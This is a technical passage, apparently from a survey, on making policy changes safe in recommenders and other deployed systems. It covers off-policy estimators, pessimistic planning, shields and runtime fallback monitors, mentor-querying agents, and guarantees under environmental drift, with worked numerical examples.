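A recommender's log contains plenty of data on items the old policy often recommended and little on the rest. Importance weighting corrects for this but gives noisy estimates. The usual alternative is a reward model, which predicts every user's click rate on every item and averages the predictions over the new policy's choices. Xu, Ye and colleagues note in *Towards Robust Off-policy Learning for Runtime Uncertainty* (2022) that such models often have the wrong form, which biases the estimate.

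A "doubly robust" estimate starts from a model's predictions and uses importance weights to correct their errors. In the app, suppose a model correctly predicts a 50% click rate for articles but predicts 70% for clips. Its estimate for the new policy is 0.60. The 100 people who saw clips clicked 10 percentage points less often than predicted. Giving each of them a weight of 5 lowers the estimate by 0.05, to the correct 0.55.

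Both corrections fail if the recorded probabilities are wrong. Xu and colleagues describe an advertising system that, at peak hours, sends some traffic to a simpler backup because the main policy responds too slowly. Suppose the app does this for a fifth of visits and the backup always shows articles. Only 8% of visitors then see clips, but the logged probability is still 10%. Importance weighting would put the new policy at about 0.50, just below the current one, and the company would reject an improvement because of a logging error. To address this, Xu and colleagues use a robust policy of the kind described earlier, where the adversary can change the recorded probabilities within a set range.

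Jeunen and Goethals (2022), in *Pessimistic decision-making for recommender systems*, keep the reward model but lower its estimates more where there is less data. Suppose an app has shown one clip 10,000 times and got 500 clicks, and another 20 times and got 2 clicks. The estimated click rates are 5% and 10%, so a planner that uses them directly promotes the second clip. A pessimistic planner might first subtract two standard errors from each estimate. The first falls to about 4.6% and the second to below zero, so the planner keeps showing the first clip. Jeunen and Goethals get their error estimates from a simple Bayesian regression with exact formulas. In simulations, pessimism improved the recommendations, most of all where the old policy had randomised little, data were scarce and there were many items to choose from. It also reduced the optimizer's curse, which is the tendency to overestimate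 the value of the option with the highest estimate.

As with worst-case planning, the company may never find out whether the second clip is really twice as good.

### Exploring from the production policy

One approach is to release a cautious improvement, collect data from it, and repeat. Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, start with the production policy and train a new policy on its log. The new policy replaces the current one only when the lower bound on the new policy's return exceeds the upper bound on the current policy's return. Users then see the new policy's choices, which may include things the old policy rarely showed.

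The ranking experiments used three public search datasets, with simulated users clicking on the top ten results. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the ranker orders those results. After 10 million searches with reliable clicks, the safe method scored 0.43 on one dataset, compared with 0.35 for a method that learned only from the production ranker's log. The safe method matched an ordinary online method that explored without a safety test.

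In the hardest setting, where users clicked on 40% of the useless results they looked at and 60% of the best ones, the safe method never released a new ranker. This helped on one dataset, where the unrestricted online ranker got worse and finished at 0.60 while the production ranker stayed at 0.64. On the other two, the online ranker reached 0.40 and 0.72, while the safe method stayed at 0.32 and 0.69.

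Jagerman and colleagues observed no bad release in any experiment, but the theory behind this result is weaker than it looks. The algorithm tests each policy on the log used to train it, although the bound requires fresh data. It also repeats the test after every interaction, while the theorem's 90% guarantee holds only at any single moment.

A variant that compared the two estimates without confidence bounds was just as safe in the experiments and often improved faster. The bounds may still matter when the old policy is already good, which is when Laroche and colleagues found that caution matters most. The experiments did not test that case. Their production rankers had learned from only 0.1% of the training data, so most changes were improvements.

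### Items that nobody has seen

New songs, films and products are harder to evaluate because the old policy could not have shown them, so the logs contain no feedback on them. They therefore add nothing to an importance-weighted estimate. If a new policy gives 10% of its recommendations to new films, the estimate counts the reward from that 10% as zero.

*Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues, 2025) tested policy-learning methods in a simulator built from a million film ratings, with 800 existing films and 200 new ones. The researchers generated 500,000 logged recommendations from each of several old policies and set the floor at 95% of the old policy's return. Standard methods often fell below the floor, including one whose conservative reward model became overconfident about mediocre films that the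 old policy had shown. A method that checked the lower bound throughout training never fell below the floor, but it hardly ever recommended a new film, even when the old policy was far worse than choosing at random.

Kiyohara and colleagues then allowed several releases and applied the floor to their average. If the first release beats the floor, the next one may fall below it to try new items, as long as the average still meets the floor. The table gives results from a second experiment, in which the system matched documents to 10,000 labels, 2,000 of them new. Returns are relative to the old policy.

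| Method | Return, poor old policy | New items | Return, near-optimal old policy | New items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard off-policy learning | 0.84 | 16.7% | 0.56 | 13.1% |
| Conservative reward model | 0.84 | 28.4% | 0.59 | 30.1% |
| Old policy, with 5% random new items | 0.99 | 5.0% | 0.98 | 5.0% |
| Safe method, one release | 1.09 | 9.1% | 1.04 | 1.1% |
| Safe method, five releases | 1.03 | 10.8% | 0.97 | 2.4% |

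The first two methods fell below the floor in all 30 runs. The safe method did well when the old policy was poor. When the old policy was near-optimal, five releases doubled the share of new items, but only to 2.4%. In that case, 2 of the 30 runs also fell below the floor, although the paper's text describes the record as perfect.

In that case the crude rule in the third row looks better. It showed twice as many new items, kept a slightly higher return and never fell below the floor. It is safe because a system that follows the old policy 95% of the time keeps at least 95% of its return, as long as rewards cannot be negative. A company with a good recommender and a tolerance of 5% could start with this rule, without any off-policy evaluation.

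The averaged floor also protects users less than it seems to. If the first release returns 1.05, the second can fall to 0.85 and the average will still be 0.95. People who use the app only during the second release get no benefit from the first one's surplus.

A smaller problem is that the finished policy is not fully independent of its test data. Kiyohara and colleagues train on one half of the log and compute the bound on the other, but after every training step they also use the second half to decide how strongly to pull the policy towards the old one. Computing the bound once, at the end, on a third portion of the log would fix this.

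### When the old policy never randomised

Many rules in public policy are deterministic so that anyone can check how they work. Such a rule always makes the same decision in the same circumstances, so the logs contain no examples of the alternative for importance weighting to reweight. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) studies one such rule in Dane County, Wisconsin, where an algorithm advises judges on whether to release people before trial. Part of the algorithm adds up points for risk factors and flags anyone with 4 or more, out of an observed maximum of 6, as a risk for violent crime. It flags everyone with 5 points, so no amount of data from the rule can show directly what would happen if it didn't.

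The data came from a randomised trial of 1,891 cases before one judge, who saw the algorithm's output in 948 of them. The trial measures the effect of showing the output, compared with showing nothing, at each score. To extrapolate, Ben-Michael and colleagues assumed that the effect of a given recommendation changes only gradually from one score to the next. For "no flag", the largest change between neighbouring scores in the data was 1.6 percentage points, and they allowed for changes of several times that size. If the limit is three times the observed change, the effect of not flagging someone with a score of 5 can differ by at most 9.6 percentage points from the effect at a score of 3, before sampling error. For "flag", the largest change was 43.3 percentage points, and a limit three times that size is too loose to rule anything out. The data could therefore support a more lenient rule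 but not a stricter one.

Ben-Michael and colleagues used 80% confidence bands to choose the threshold with the largest worst-case gain over the existing rule. This is the easy case of robust regret, because the data include the existing rule's results. If no other threshold has a positive worst-case gain, the method keeps the existing one.

Whether the method changed the old threshold of 4 points depended on how bad a violent crime is compared with an unnecessary flag. If a crime is up to 7 times as bad, the method raised the threshold to at least 6 points, even when it allowed changes 10 times as large as those in the data. This would cut the number of people flagged by 95%. When the method allowed changes 3 times as large, it kept the threshold at 4 if a crime is at least 13 times as bad. The case for a higher threshold was that showing the output had no measurable effect on violent crime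 except at 6 points, although above 4 points it raised the judge's use of cash bail by more than 30 percentage points.

The method had almost no basis for changing other parts of the system. Two other risk scores have six levels each, which left too little to extrapolate from. For the overall bail recommendation, some combinations were extremely rare, and only three cases had both a recommendation of cash bail and a score of 3 for the risk of new crime. The method kept the existing rule for all these parts, but Ben-Michael and colleagues stress that a lack of strong evidence for a change does not show that the existing rule is desirable.

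The guarantee also depends on the assumption of gradual change, which the trial cannot confirm, so it seems to have a weaker basis than randomisation would provide. A company that can randomise 1% of its decisions should probably do so, because even a little randomisation makes importance weighting possible, though the estimates may be noisy.

### What feedback leaves out

Every test in this section protects an average of whatever the log records. If the app's new policy raised the click rate from 51% to 55% overall, it would pass even if it lowered the rate to 31% for one user in ten. A separate limit for that group would catch the problem, but only if someone had defined the group and a tenth of the data were enough for the test.

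Other harms don't appear in the feedback. A click doesn't show whether the person later regretted the time they spent, and a high rating may come from someone who didn't know that the task had failed, like Kongsilp's simulated customers. People who leave stop producing clicks. Harm to anyone other than the user is usually missing too.

The pre-trial study had better outcome data than most products do, but it counted the flag as a harm and left out the detention that might follow. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that their guarantee holds only for the values of whoever decides how much each harm counts, and may not hold for an arrestee who weighs the harms differently. When they included the judge's decisions, there was too much uncertainty to improve reliably on the existing rule.

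A company can record more than clicks. For example, it can ask a random sample of users a week later whether they were glad they opened the app, and reweight their answers the same way it reweights clicks. But if only one visit in a hundred produces an answer, a test that needs 8,200 observations will take 820,000 visits.

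## When should a running system hand control to a fallback?

A new policy can pass every test on the old policy's logs and still meet a situation that those logs barely cover. The company therefore needs a rule for deciding, while the system is running, whether the new policy may act or a fallback should take over. Most research on such rules concerns aircraft, robots and cars.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a tight turn over Arizona in May 2016. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice warned of the altitude and the instructor radioed three times, but the unconscious pilot could not respond. An automatic system then levelled the wings, pulled up and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

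In the general design, a monitor watches the system and the main controller's commands, and a backup controller can replace those commands. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, points out that an alarm alone is not enough, as the radio calls also showed. The safety guarantee doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so engineers don't have to repeat the proof each time that controller changes. This design would suit a product that changes as often as Cursor's coding model, if someone could specify what the product must avoid.

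### Shields

A shield blocks any action that it cannot verify as safe using a model of the environment. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to install one. A pre-shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield is easier to add to an existing system because it lets the policy choose freely and replaces the choice only if it is unsafe.

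The strictest kind allows no risk at all. Its designer builds it as follows:

1. Mark every unsafe state, such as a drone hitting a building.
2. Mark every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds no new states.
4. During operation, allow only actions that cannot lead to a marked state.

Step 2 detects danger before a collision happens. In one of Könighofer and colleagues' examples, a drone can fly north or east from a certain cell, and the wind could push either move into a building. Entering the cell is not itself a collision, but it leaves the drone no safe move, so the shield must keep the drone out. The designer needs a separate emergency rule, such as landing, in case the drone gets there anyway.

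Where some risk is unavoidable, the shield can allow an action if the safest possible behaviour afterwards would keep the chance of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps below a limit. Könighofer and colleagues tried limits of 0%, 3% and 5% in a simulated drone delivery task with wind. Lower limits led to fewer collisions during training. The drones with limits of 3% and 5% learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded drone and the drone with a 0% limit, which took a long route around a building.

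An unshielded system can do its task reasonably well and still be unsafe. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent had to cross slippery ground beside lava. It eventually earned a reasonable reward without a shield, but it kept falling into the lava throughout training, which rarely happened with a shield.

### Risks that add up

Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with four decisions in a row, where the designer wants the total chance of disaster to stay within 10%. At each decision, action A is safe and action B has a 10% chance of disaster. The shield, which approves or blocks each action, allows B at the first decision because choosing A from then on would keep the total at 10%. It allows B at every later decision for the same reason, without counting the risk already taken. A policy that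 takes B all four times therefore has a 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34% chance of disaster.

The shield could instead track the risks already taken and allow B only once, but Könighofer and colleagues say that such rules tend to be conservative and hard to compute. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (le Court et al., 2025) shows that adding information to each state can provide a strict guarantee if the designer knows the probabilities that matter for safety.

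Another remedy is to divide a total risk budget among the steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) does this with a backup policy. Its method allows a learned action only if the backup could then return the system to a known safe region within a fixed number of steps, with high probability. The total risk is at most the sum of the risks allowed at each step. A 5% budget split evenly over 1,000 steps therefore allows only 0.005% per step, and verifying a risk that small takes a very accurate model.

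All of these methods rely on the model being right. A drone with a shield that blocks every state marked as a collision can still fly into a building if its camera mistakes the building for open sky.

### Building a shield from logged data

Shields usually require a model that someone has already built. Galesloot and colleagues construct one from the old policy's log and combine it with SPIBB, which copies the old policy where data are thin. Their procedure has five steps:

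1. Estimate an interval for each transition probability, wide enough that all the intervals are correct together with 90% probability.
2. For each action in each state, compute the worst-case chance of failing to reach a target state without first entering an unsafe one, assuming the safest choices afterwards.
3. Block the action if this chance is above a limit θ.
4. Remove blocked actions from the old policy and share their probability equally among the actions that remain.
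5. Run SPIBB with this corrected policy as the baseline.

Step 4 improves on ordinary SPIBB, which would copy the old policy's dangerous behavior wherever the log held too little data to justify a change.

Besides a log, the method needs someone to list the unsafe and target states and say which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are. The theory also assumes that every state has at least one action that meets the limit. In the experiments, when no action in a state met the limit, the program allowed the action that came closest and any others nearly as good.

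Galesloot and colleagues tested the method on four simulated problems, with 1,000 runs for each setting. Shielding helped most when data were scarce. The largest problem was a simplified Pacman game with about 118,000 states. There, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better on average than all unshielded runs did on average, at every dataset size. On a frozen lake with holes in the ice, shielded policies learned from small logs avoided the holes but never reached the goal. With enough data, the shielded and unshielded methods usually performed about equally well.

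Part of the gain probably comes from the extra information the shield has about where the holes are and which moves could lead to them, rather than from the log. The lake has 64 cells and 4 moves, and each move can end in up to 3 cells. Under the paper's formula, it takes about 480 observations of a move in a cell to narrow the interval to 0.1 either side of the estimate. With 3 observations, the count SPIBB required in this test, the interval excludes almost nothing, so the shield must rely mainly on the extra information.

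The shield also guarantees only that, with 90% probability, a safe enough continuation exists after every allowed action. The policy may not follow that continuation, and the shield does not account for risks already taken, so they can add up, as in the four-decision example. The limit θ was 20% in three of the four problems. It stayed the same as the logs grew and the intervals narrowed, so the shield allowed more actions, and in some problems the corrected old policy got worse with more data.

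### A pessimist with a mentor

For a news feed or a general assistant, nobody can list all the unsafe states in advance. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that doesn't need such a list. It can ask a mentor, either a person or a trusted policy, to choose an action for it.

The agent starts with a set of possible world models and a probability for each, which it updates as it observes more. At each step it takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, so a larger β gives a larger uncertainty set. It then picks the policy with the best worst-case return over this set, as in robust planning.

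Suppose there are four models and two feeds, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

| Model | Belief | Value of new feed | Value of familiar feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

With β = 0.8, the agent considers the first two models and picks the new feed, whose worst value is 0.70. With β = 0.9, it adds the third model and picks the familiar feed, whose worst value is 0.55.

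Such an agent might never discover anything new, so Cohen and Hutter have it learn from the mentor. Before acting, it draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to its beliefs, and computes how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers to the mentor if this value exceeds its own worst-case value plus a random positive number, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

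In the example with β = 0.9, suppose the agent draws a mentor worth 0.75. Its own worst-case value is 0.55, so it defers if the random number is below 0.20, the difference between the two. If the random number is chosen uniformly between 0 and 2, as in one of Cohen and Hutter's suggestions, this happens 10% of the time. The agent defers more often when the mentor might do much better.

Cohen and Hutter prove three main results:

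- In the long run, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's.
- The probability of asking the mentor falls to zero.
- For any event that has never happened, a high enough β makes it very likely that the agent will never be the first to cause it.

The third result covers disasters that the designers never thought of. To see why it holds, we can copy the true model of the world and change the copy so that all rewards stop forever once some event E happens. Until E happens, both models predict the same observations, so no data can lower the agent's belief in the copy relative to its belief in the true model. If β is high enough, the copy is always among the models the agent considers. Any action that causes E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks something else or asks the mentor.

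The chance that the agent breaks this rule is at most

(1 − β)/w,

where w is the agent's initial belief in the gloomy copy. If w is one in a million, keeping the chance below 1% requires β = 0.99999999. An agent this pessimistic takes seriously almost every model it can think of, and may rely on its mentor for a very long time. Cohen and Hutter cannot say how long, because their results on performance and queries describe only the limit. They suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the agent begins with more belief in the truth.

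The proof applies equally to good and bad events. The agent cannot tell an unprecedented disaster from an unprecedented improvement, so it avoids causing either. It can still do better than its mentor by familiar means. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, heads earns 1 and tails earns 0.5, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

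This agent is practical only with a very simple collection of models. If the collection includes every environment a program could simulate, the exact calculation is uncomputable. The collection must also contain the true model, and the event must be simple enough for the models to detect. A smaller collection makes the calculation easier but is more likely to leave out the true model.

### Multiplying instead of adding

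A learner can't make up for a catastrophe by doing well later, but most theories of learning allow this because they add up rewards. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) instead treats the payoff in each round as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened so far. The product of these payoffs is the chance of getting through all the rounds without a catastrophe.

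The usual standard for a good learner is that its average loss per round shrinks to zero. Suppose a learner makes about √T mistakes in T rounds, and each mistake has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe:

| Rounds | Mistakes | Share of rounds with a mistake | Chance of no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 60% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 0.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | Almost zero |

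This learner keeps improving by the usual standard, yet it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues require the total shortfall in survival chances, compared with a mentor, to go to zero. They also require the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help to go to zero.

In general, no learner can meet both requirements. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which the learner asks the mentor a question goes to zero, then in the worst case the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would never cause one. This holds even if advice about one situation is nearly as good in similar situations, a condition they call local generalization.

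Their proof divides the situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so the learner can't use an answer from one section to work out the correct action in another. Suppose there are a million rounds, about 32,000 sections and 1,000 questions. The learner gets no answer for at least 97% of the sections, and it guesses wrongly in about half of those. The sections are so narrow that each mistake adds only about a 1 in 126,000 chance of catastrophe on average. But the learner makes nearly half a million mistakes, so its chance of getting through all the rounds without a catastrophe is about 2%.

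Learning is possible if the mentor's behaviour follows a simple enough pattern. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of situations that the class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "show the new feed to users above a certain activity score" have a VC dimension of 1, because no cutoff can include a less active user while excluding a more active one. The situations must also not be too concentrated in a few places. If an adversary can choose them freely, the class needs a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter measure. Ordinary learning without catastrophes works under the same conditions.

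Plaut and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy. At random moments it checks the candidates against the mentor and lowers the weights of those that disagree, which keeps the number of mistakes small. It also compares the current situation with earlier ones in which it asked for help because the situation was unfamiliar and the mentor chose the action it now proposes. If none of these is close enough, it asks for help. This limits the damage from any single mistake, and together the two parts bring the total shortfall to zero.

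### When there is no way back

A system could often avoid catastrophe by doing nothing, but a useful product has to do more than that. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to Markov decision processes in which the agent also has to earn rewards, may be unable to undo its actions and is never reset.

A choice between two doors illustrates the difficulty. One leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. An agent that can learn only by trying cannot tell which is which until its choice is final, but a mentor can show it the right door beforehand.

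Some earlier definitions of success miss this problem because they measure performance only from the state the agent has reached. An agent behind the wrong door scores perfectly because all its remaining options are equally bad. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent's rewards with those the mentor would have collected from the same start. They prove that the agent's average shortfall per step and the share of steps on which it asks a question both go to zero, under the conditions that made learning possible in the earlier paper, with local generalization now applied to the transition probabilities.

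The number of questions can still be enormous. The proved limit grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) for T steps, where n is how many numbers describe a situation. Ignoring constants, this gives:

| Numbers describing a situation | Share of steps with a question, after 1 million steps | Steps before the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 100 million |
| 3 | 18% | 10¹⁶ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

These are upper limits, and a real learner might need far less help. But a recommender may use hundreds of numbers per user, and the theorem gives no useful guarantee at that scale. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody has. They suggest starting from logged data, which could greatly reduce the number of questions.

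Online services already face small versions of the two doors. In the retention example, a user who left never came back. New users keep arriving, so the company can start over many times, but a user harmed by the feed may not be able to.

### Taking over in time

A fallback must work from the state in which it takes over. In the Simplex architecture, an established design for switching between controllers, engineers first identify the recoverable states. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines these as the states from which the trusted controller can keep the system safe from then on. Similarly, the guarantee in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) holds only if the system starts in a state that the safety controller can handle.

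An old policy's good record doesn't show that it can recover from the new policy's mistakes. Suppose a coding assistant is halfway through moving a customer database when a monitor hands the job to the previous version. That version may have an excellent record on jobs it started itself and still make things worse, because it has never handled a database in this state. Safe policy improvement doesn't show that the old version can recover either, because it compares returns from the usual starting point.

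Hobbs and colleagues give an example in which a monitor that waits for a rule to be broken, or almost broken, would switch to the backup too late. A car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour has not broken the rule against hitting walls, but no backup can save it. Even if the brakes could slow it as fast as gravity speeds up a falling object, it would need about 334 feet to stop.

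The monitor also takes time to detect danger. If it checks ten times a second, the car travels nearly 15 feet between checks, so braking must begin at least 349 feet from the wall. The Simplex design includes such a margin. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) states the general condition that the monitor must be able to switch, and the safe controller to react, before the system could become unsafe.

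Feeds have a slower version of this problem. Suppose a company moves 10,000 users from a feed that keeps 95% of them each week to a new one that keeps only 84%. After four weeks, the old feed would have kept about 8,150 users. Switching back after one week would leave the company with about 7,200 at the end of the fourth, while waiting all four weeks would leave it with about 4,980. Restoring the old feed does not bring back users who have already left.

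Switching early also has disadvantages. If one decision in 10,000 is dangerous and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones, it raises about 100 false alarms for each real danger. *Towards Safe World Models* recommends measuring false alarms, delays and successful recoveries together, since a system that stops constantly hasn't solved the problem. The switching rule also depends on how well engineers know which states the system can recover from. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that rules computed in advance take little computation to check, but are only as reliable as the analysis behind them and become too cautious if that analysis is restrictive.

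When the fallback is a person, answers may arrive too late if many systems ask at once. Waymo's self-driving taxis treat traffic lights without power as four-way stops but sometimes ask for confirmation before crossing. During a blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. According to Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a surge in requests created a backlog, and the delayed responses added to the congestion. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that taxis froze and caused traffic jams. A comment from Stanford CIS pointed out that some robotaxis blocked others, a problem that is hard to sort out if remote staff deal with each car separately.

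Cohen and Hutter, and Plaut and colleagues, assume in their theories that the mentor answers immediately, and they count questions over a system's whole lifetime. Even if the average is low, staff can be overloaded when the same unfamiliar event reaches every copy of a system at once. Suppose staff can answer 20 requests a minute and usually receive 10. If a blackout raises this to 100, then after ten minutes 800 requests are waiting, and staff will take 40 minutes to reach the newest. A company that relies on human help should plan for its busiest hour, and each system needs something safe to do while it waits, which for a car may not include stopping in the middle of a junction.

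A fallback can also perform worse than it did when it was last measured. In the retention example, the old feed was worth 10.26 per user because 95% of users stayed each week. If the company measured that rate a year ago and it has since fallen to 90%, the old feed is now worth only 6.90. Switching to it from a new feed that keeps 94% of users, worth 11.21, would lose more than 4 per user. To avoid this, the company could keep showing the old feed to a random share of users, perhaps 1%. That would give it a current estimate of how the fallback performs on ordinary users and confirm that the software still runs.

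## What happens to the guarantees when the environment drifts?

The old feed's weekly user retention could have fallen from 95% to 90% because its users aged, found a rival service or went on holiday, even if the feed itself didn't change. Changes like these would happen under any policy. They undermine every guarantee described so far, because each one assumes that the policy will run in the environment the data came from.

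In the earlier example of articles and clips, the policy that shows clips half the time instead of 10% passes its safety test once the log has about 8,200 visits. Suppose clips then go out of fashion and their click rate falls from 60% to 40%, while articles stay at 50%. The proposed policy now gets clicks on 45% of visits and the current one on 49%, so the company has released a worse policy. A log ten times as large would only have made the company more confident in the mistake. The current policy's click rate has also fallen, from 51% to 49%, so the old baseline of 51% is no longer the right minimum for a new policy to meet.

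### How far performance can move

*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) points out that if the environment can change arbitrarily, a policy's future return could be anything between the worst and the best possible, regardless of past data. A guarantee about future return therefore has to assume some limit on how the environment can change.

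One option is to limit how much the MDP changes from one episode to the next, where an episode is one complete run, such as one user's history with the app. Suppose the transition probabilities for each state and action move by an L1 distance of at most ε_P per episode, and the expected rewards by at most ε_R. Chandak and colleagues prove that the return of any fixed policy then changes over k episodes by at most

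k × [ γR·ε_P/(1 − γ)² + ε_R/(1 − γ) ],

where R is the largest size a reward can have.

With a discount factor of 0.95, rewards between −1 and 1 that do not drift, and ε_P = 0.01, the change in transitions can alter the mix of states the policy visits by at most (0.95/0.05) × 0.01 = 0.19. Rewards are at most 1 in size and the discount weights sum to 20, so the return can shift by at most 0.19 × 20 = 3.8 per episode. Returns in this problem lie between −20 and 20, so after 11 episodes the bound allows any possible return.

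Some problems come close to this limit. Imagine a policy that earns 1 at every step forever, which is worth 20. If each step then acquires a 0.5% chance of a permanent fall into a state that pays −1, an L1 change of 0.01, the policy is worth 16.5. The same amount of drift does much less damage in the retention example, where lowering the current policy's staying probability from 0.95 to 0.945 reduces its value from 10.26 to 9.78. Because the bound has to cover both cases, it is too loose to show that a particular policy will still be good next month. (Chandak and colleagues give an example that meets the bound exactly, but its discount factor is zero, which removes the transition term.)

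### Forecasting both policies

Chandak and colleagues therefore make an assumption about performance itself. They suppose that each policy's return follows a smooth curve over time, plus independent noise, and that the curve is a weighted sum of known shapes, such as waves of different lengths. Their algorithm, SPIN, adds forecasting to the Seldonian procedure of searching on one part of the log and testing on another:

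1. Split the log into a training part and a test part.
2. For any policy under consideration, use importance weighting to estimate the return it would have had in each past episode.
3. Fit a curve to these estimates and extend it to the future episode of interest.
4. Calculate a margin of error for the forecast with a method called the wild bootstrap.
5. Search the training part for the policy with the highest lower bound on its forecast return.
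6. On the test part, forecast both this policy and the existing one. Switch only if the new policy's lower bound is above the existing policy's upper bound.
7. Collect more data and repeat.

Suppose that over ten months the estimated click rate of a new feed fell by one point a month, from 60% to 51%, while the current feed stayed at 53%. The new feed averaged 55.5%, so a test that pools the whole log favours it. If the trend continues, the new feed will fall to 50% next month, so SPIN would keep the current feed.

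The forecast's margin of error is hard to calculate because there is only one history to fit. The wild bootstrap simulates others by keeping the fitted curve and giving each past episode's error a 50% chance of being reversed, so an estimate that was 2 points above the curve ends up either 2 above or 2 below. Fitting a new curve to the simulated history gives a slightly different forecast, and repeating this thousands of times shows how far off the original forecast could be. The method also works when errors are larger in some episodes than in others, which is common when several policies produced the log.

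For a 95% guarantee, each of the two bounds in step 6 may fail 2.5% of the time. The theory guarantees this accuracy only in the limit of a very long history, and only if the user has chosen suitable shapes for the curve. SPIN also reuses its test data in later rounds, which weakens the guarantee further. Step 6 is the same strict comparison that the welcome screen failed earlier. When a slump affects both feeds alike, forecasting the difference between them would probably need less data.

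### Slow change can be more deceptive

Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated recommender, where the reward for each product rose and fell with the seasons, and on a simulator of type 1 diabetes, where a patient's sensitivity to insulin varied. The existing policy was close to the best one for the starting conditions. A failure meant using a policy worse than the existing one, and the target was a failure rate of at most 5%. The table gives the recommender results, averaged over many settings of each algorithm. The "no-drift test" is a similar safety test that assumes a stationary environment.

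| Speed of change | Gain, SPIN | Failures, SPIN | Gain, no-drift test | Failures, no-drift test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 0.62 | 0.0% | 0.85 | 0.0% |
| 1 | 0.28 | 4.7% | 0.12 | 19.8% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 6.4% | 0.07 | 15.3% |
| 3 | 0.18 | 6.6% | 0.07 | 11.9% |

The no-drift test failed most often when change was slowest. Fast change makes the estimated returns vary widely, which widens the test's margins of error, so it seldom approves a new policy. Slow change leaves the margins narrow, so the test approves policies that are about to get worse. A team that ignores drift because its users change only gradually could be making a serious mistake. However, the table shows only how many failures occurred, not how large they were, and a failure under slow change may do less harm.

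SPIN came much closer to the target but missed it slightly at the two higher speeds. Most of its protection came from the safety test. A version that forecast returns but skipped the test failed about 38% to 40% of the time whenever the environment was changing. In the diabetes simulator, where returns need not follow the assumed curves, SPIN and the no-drift test achieved similar gains, but only SPIN was safe. The recommender was a favourable case for SPIN because a sum of waves fits a seasonal cycle well.

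SPIN has two stated limits. Performance must change smoothly, which rules out sudden breaks such as a competitor's launch or a damaged sensor. The drift must also be independent of past actions, so SPIN does not cover users who change because of what the system showed them.

### Using the calendar

A curve fitted to a short history can also be badly wrong when extended. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (Shimizu, Narita and colleagues, 2025) uses past moments that resemble the future one. To predict next Saturday, its estimator applies importance weighting only to past Saturdays and counts each about seven times as much to make up for the missing days. A reward model trained on the whole log then estimates the change between those Saturdays and the next one. Narrower categories, such as Saturdays in December, make the comparison fairer but leave less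 data, so the method also uses the log to choose the categories.

This approach can handle abrupt changes that recur, such as weekends and holidays. In a simulation with eight seasons, it followed the second year's ups and downs using only the first year's log. The trend-fitting method that SPIN builds on was far off in some seasons.

Shimizu and colleagues also trained policies on a month of logs from Kuaishou and evaluated them on the following month. The reward was the share of each video that people watched. Their method scored 1.67, compared with 1.39 for trend-fitting and 1.48 for a simple reward model that ignored time. The advantage is uncertain because the scores varied by 0.3 to 0.6 between the ten runs and were off-policy estimates. The method has no safety test, and one summer month of data includes no event like Christmas.

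### Transitions that vary within the uncertainty set

Robust planning offers protection against drift without a forecast of how the environment will change. So far, the adversary has had to pick one model from the uncertainty set U and keep it. In a changing environment, it could pick new transition probabilities from U at every step. This gives the adversary more options, so the planner's guaranteed return can only fall or stay the same.

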